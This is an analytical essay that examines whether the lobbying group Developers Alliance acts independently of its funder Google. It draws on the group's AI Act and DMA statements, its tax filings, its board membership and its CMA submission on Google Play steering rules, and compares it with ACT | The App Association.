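Developers Alliance does not appear to have replied publicly to the watchdogs. Its clearest statement about its funding is at the end of a submission to the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), from the summer of 2026 or later. It disclosed there that Google supports it financially and said that its positions are "formulated independent of any funder oversight". Its policy papers, its tax filings and the better-documented case of ACT | The App Association help to test that claim, but none of them settles it.

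### What the association asks lawmakers for

The best evidence of Developers Alliance's position on the AI Act is a letter dated 27 November 2023, shortly before negotiators settled the law. In the letter, published as BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), Developers Alliance and five other associations, including CCIA, argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than types of technology. They objected to classing some models as "highly capable" or "high impact" because those labels were not clearly linked to the risk of the products built on the models. They also opposed new copyright duties. Their one request with an obvious benefit for app developers was a formal mechanism for model makers to share information about their models' capabilities and limitations.

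This was milder than the outright rejection BSA had called for in September 2022. Still, the six associations wrote on behalf of "European and International companies from the Information Technology sector" and did not mention small firms or app developers.

Small firms are much more prominent in the March 2025 submission on the US government's AI Action Plan. Developers Alliance argued that new AI companies cannot grow under burdens "that only the largest companies can comply with". Its main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI, which it said required anyone who develops or uses AI to carry out annual impact assessments. That overstates the law, which as passed in 2024 covered only high-risk systems and exempted many firms with fewer than 50 employees from the assessments.

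The association proposed a single federal approach to the most powerful models, with states free to address the specific risks of consumer-facing apps. This is a strange division for app developers to want, because a small app company could face different rules in every state while the makers of the largest models would follow one set. On privacy, however, the association asked for one federal law to override the state laws, which would save small developers a lot of duplicated work.

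Jake Ward's statement on the DMA, which Harris published on 16 April 2025, is shorter and more political. Ward said that developers did not need "higher prices and more red tape", and that the EU had spent a decade "stifling the success of American tech companies". He did not explain which rule would raise prices, or how.

Ward was probably responding to the Commission's preliminary findings against Alphabet of 19 March, since the first final DMA decisions, against Apple and Meta, came only on 23 April. One of the March findings was that Google prevented app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside Google Play. Ending that restriction seems unlikely to burden developers. ACT | The App Association criticised the same findings, and its president, Morgan Reed, said in *Statement from ACT* (2025) that DMA enforcement "does not foster a culture of innovation".

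### Where the money comes from

Google's share of the budget remains unknown. US tax filings do not list who paid, but they show that little of the money comes from ordinary dues. According to ProPublica's *Application Developers Alliance*, revenue peaked at $5.6 million in 2014 and was about $1.3 million a year from 2018 to 2020. It rose to $2.8 million in 2021, then fell to $250,454 in 2024.

Civic Intelligence's *Application Developers Alliance* reproduces the 2021 filing in more detail. Member dues came to $95,000, about 3 per cent of revenue. The association recorded the other $2.73 million as "program services", which could mean sponsorship, event fees or payments for particular projects. Because it reported no contributions, it did not have to file the schedule on which non-profits list their large contributors. It was owed $1.78 million at the end of the year, which suggests a few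 large payers rather than thousands of small ones.

It also reported $205,836 in lobbying and political costs for 2021, more than twice its income from dues, so dues alone could not have covered them. It spent $470,288 in Europe, where it had one office and one employee. That sum covers all its activities there, not just lobbying.

Developers who sign up have no formal control over the association. In the 2021 filing, the association answered "no" when asked whether anyone had the power to elect its directors or approve the board's decisions. Allied for Startups, by contrast, says its member associations vote on its mandate every year.

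The board appears to have included a Google lobbyist. ProPublica lists Kareem Ghanem as a director from 2022 to 2024, and Google's senior director of government affairs and public policy has the same name. The filings do not give directors' employers, but this is very probably the same person. Ghanem was one of eight unpaid directors. Another, Todd Moore of the small studio TMSOFT, had served since at least 2014. One director can't outvote seven, but a Google official on the board would hear of the association's plans early and could argue against them. The association's conflict-of-interest policy bars directors with a conflict from the discussion and the vote. It is unclear whether the board would apply this to a Google employee when it discussed the DMA.

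The low revenue for 2024 may be misleading. Lucido's *Developers Alliance* lists a separate Washington non-profit with the same name and a very similar mission. That non-profit took in $361,000 that year and spent nothing. If it is the older body's successor, some of the money may have moved there, but Lucido does not explain how the two are connected.

Google's account matches the association's. Google's *Transparency* says the company respects the "independence and agency" of the groups it supports and does not necessarily endorse their positions. Google forbids them to use its money for political expenditures and reserves the right to stop paying any that do. Both sides have an obvious interest in describing the relationship this way, so their agreement adds little evidence that the description is accurate.

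### The stronger case against ACT

The evidence about ACT is different in quality because some of it comes from inside the organisation. The Star's *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* reports that four former employees said Apple played a dominant behind-the-scenes role in shaping ACT's positions. ACT confirmed that Apple supplied more than half of its sponsorship revenue in 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Apple's Quietly Funding an 'Astroturf Lobbying Group' Claiming to Represent App Developers*. ACT's executives denied taking direction from Apple but said they considered its views. A spokesperson, Karen Groppe, said ACT's members drive its agenda.

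ACT has also sided with Apple against app developers in court, intervening on Apple's behalf in a 2022 case in Paris that Silva and colleagues describe. The French economy ministry called the intervention "purely opportunistic, dilatory and unnecessary", and the court fined Apple €1 million for imposing abusive terms on French app developers. In their 2023 complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl asked the EU Transparency Register to ban ACT. A ban would have limited ACT's access to the European Parliament and to Commission officials.

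Nobody appears to have published anything comparable from former staff of Developers Alliance. ACT is also much larger. ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology* lists its 2024 revenue as $15.5 million, about 60 times what the older Developers Alliance body took in. But a small budget can make a group more dependent on a single funder, since even a modest payment may cover most of its salaries.

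Krista Brown, then a senior policy analyst at the American Economic Liberties Project, nevertheless grouped the two together. She is quoted in the Gizmodo article as saying that ACT, "like the Developer's Alliance and the Connected Commerce Council", had been exposed as a Big Tech front group. Brown's organisation campaigns in the US for tougher antitrust enforcement and is not connected with either of the European watchdogs' reports. Brown gave reasons only for the charge against ACT. The article includes no evidence about Developers Alliance and no response from it, so the remark is evidence of little more than the group's reputation among its opponents.

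### Funding without instructions

The watchdogs accept that groups can take a gatekeeper's money and still oppose it, as EDRi has done with Apple. They also mention the free-expression group Article 19, whose regional offices have received donations worth 0.7 per cent of its total income. Google funds some of its critics, including Access Now and Public Knowledge, which supported a US bill to open up app stores.

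These examples show that funding does not always buy agreement. They support Developers Alliance less than they appear to, because Apple's donation was a tiny part of EDRi's budget, and EDRi could have lost it without much harm. An association that depended on Google for half its income would risk much more by disagreeing with the company.

A funder also doesn't need to give instructions to have influence. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* argues that research and policy groups may sincerely believe their own analysis, but companies fund them because it mostly supports the companies' positions. If the same is true here, Developers Alliance could be entirely honest about the lack of oversight, and lawmakers would still hear more from developers who agree with Google than from those who don't. *Platform lobbying* describes a subtler effect, in which even donations without conditions may limit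 the criticism that recipients are willing to make in public.

SOMO's argument is plausible but hard to test. It would apply to almost any group that agrees with a sponsor, and that agreement also attracts watchdogs' attention. *Platform lobbying* warns of a similar selection bias in watchdog reports, which concentrate on cases where companies seem to have got their way. If Developers Alliance has quietly disagreed with Google, nobody would have had much reason to write about it.

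### A hiring tool built on a large company's model

Shared positions are weak evidence of control when app developers have their own reasons to agree with Google. In the dispute over general-purpose AI, some developers had such reasons and others didn't. If a firm of ten people builds the high-risk recruitment tool from the earlier example on a large company's language model, the firm is the tool's provider, and the employers who buy it to rank job applicants are the deployers.

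European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, written before the Act was adopted, identifies five duties in the draft that such a firm might be unable to meet alone. The alliance wanted model makers to bring their models into line with the rules as far as possible before selling access to them. Roughly, the work would divide like this:

| Duty in the draft Act | If the model's maker is exempt | If the maker shares the duties |
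|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The small firm assesses both the model and its own tool | The maker assesses the model, and the small firm assesses its use in hiring |
| Data (Article 10) | The small firm answers for training data it cannot see | The maker checks the model's training data, and the small firm checks any data it adds |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The small firm must document a model it did not design | Each documents what it built |
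| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | The small firm can test the model only from outside | The maker tests and corrects the model, and the small firm tests the rankings |
| Quality management (Article 17) | The small firm must vouch for a development process it did not run | Each manages its own process |

The employers' duties, such as having a person oversee the results, are the same either way.

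If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men because of the small firm's scoring formula, the firm can fix it under either arrangement. If the cause is the model's training data, the firm can filter the results or switch to another model, but only the maker can correct the model. An exempt maker would have no duty under the Act to do so, and the small firm would still be responsible for the tool. The information-sharing that BSA, Developers Alliance and the others asked for in 2023 would help the firm find the fault but would not oblige the maker to fix it.

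The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which takes no Big Tech money, also argues that it is cheaper for the maker of an advanced model to do the checks once, because a handful of companies make the most advanced models while hundreds of smaller ones may build on them. The industry answers that duties on the maker raise costs for small firms too. The maker can pass its costs on, and a small firm that trains its own general-purpose model would carry the duties itself. Developers Alliance's 2025 complaint about burdens that only the largest companies can bear is similar, though it concerned US law.

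The disagreement depends on how many uses a model's maker would have to test for. In an invented example, 100 small firms build on the same model, 20 of them make hiring tools, and testing the model for use in hiring costs €200,000. If each of the 20 does its own test, they spend €4 million in total. If the maker tests once and spreads the cost over all 100 customers, each pays €2,000. But the maker can't foresee every use, and might have to test for many other risky ones. If all the testing costs €6 million, each customer pays €60,000, including the 80 whose products are low-risk.

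The alliance is therefore right about cost if one set of tests can serve many uses; otherwise, the industry has a point. The alliance's argument about access is harder to answer, because a small firm can't inspect training data that the maker keeps secret, however much it spends.

Developers of recipe apps and hiring tools could reasonably want different laws, so Developers Alliance's signature on the 2023 letter is poor evidence that Google decided the association's position. At most, it suggests that the association gave more weight to the worries of model makers than to those of firms building high-risk products.

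### Google Play

App-store fees are a better test, since every percentage point a developer saves is money Google loses. Developers Alliance has mostly taken Google's side on them. The CMA had proposed steering rules that would let developers direct customers to offers outside Google Play and would limit what Google could charge when they did. Developers Alliance asked the CMA to wait and see how Google's own new terms, which took effect in the UK on 30 June 2026, worked in practice.

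Its main argument was that most small developers can't afford to run their own billing, refunds and customer support. Google Play handles these for them, along with taxes, in more than 195 markets. That may well be true, but it is a weak argument against letting developers leave Google's billing, because a studio that is happy with it can stay when others leave.

The objection to limits on fees is stronger. If Google earns less from the store, it may spend less on security and on the developer tools that come with it. The association said that small developers would welcome lower fees, and quoted one view that "every percent counts when you're small". But it gave no estimate of what developers would gain from lower fees or lose from worse services, and it did not ask Google to change anything.

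In a March 2026 letter to the Commission, Developers Alliance objected on security grounds to links that lead to content the app's developer doesn't own or control, as reported in MLex's *DMA's 'link-out' rules risk harming users, Developers Alliance warns* (2026). It told the CMA that somebody could later change such a page to spread malware without the developer knowing.

Other app developers welcomed the Commission's approach. In the Coalition for App Fairness's *Commission confirms Google's anti-steering practices violate the Digital Markets Act*, policy counsel Gene Burrus said Google could neither stop developers from communicating with their customers nor "tax developers for offering better deals". The coalition is not a neutral representative of small studios either, because its founders include Epic Games and Spotify, which can afford their own payment systems and have much more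 to gain from steering.

Developers Alliance's position on app stores is at least consistent. Hainzinger reported that when Ward returned as chair in February 2025, the association's stated priorities included countering bills aimed at "the Google and Apple app ecosystems" and lawsuits against the app marketplace. A public dispute with Google over fees or store rules would be strong evidence of the association's independence, but neither its UK submission nor the other statements described here contain one.
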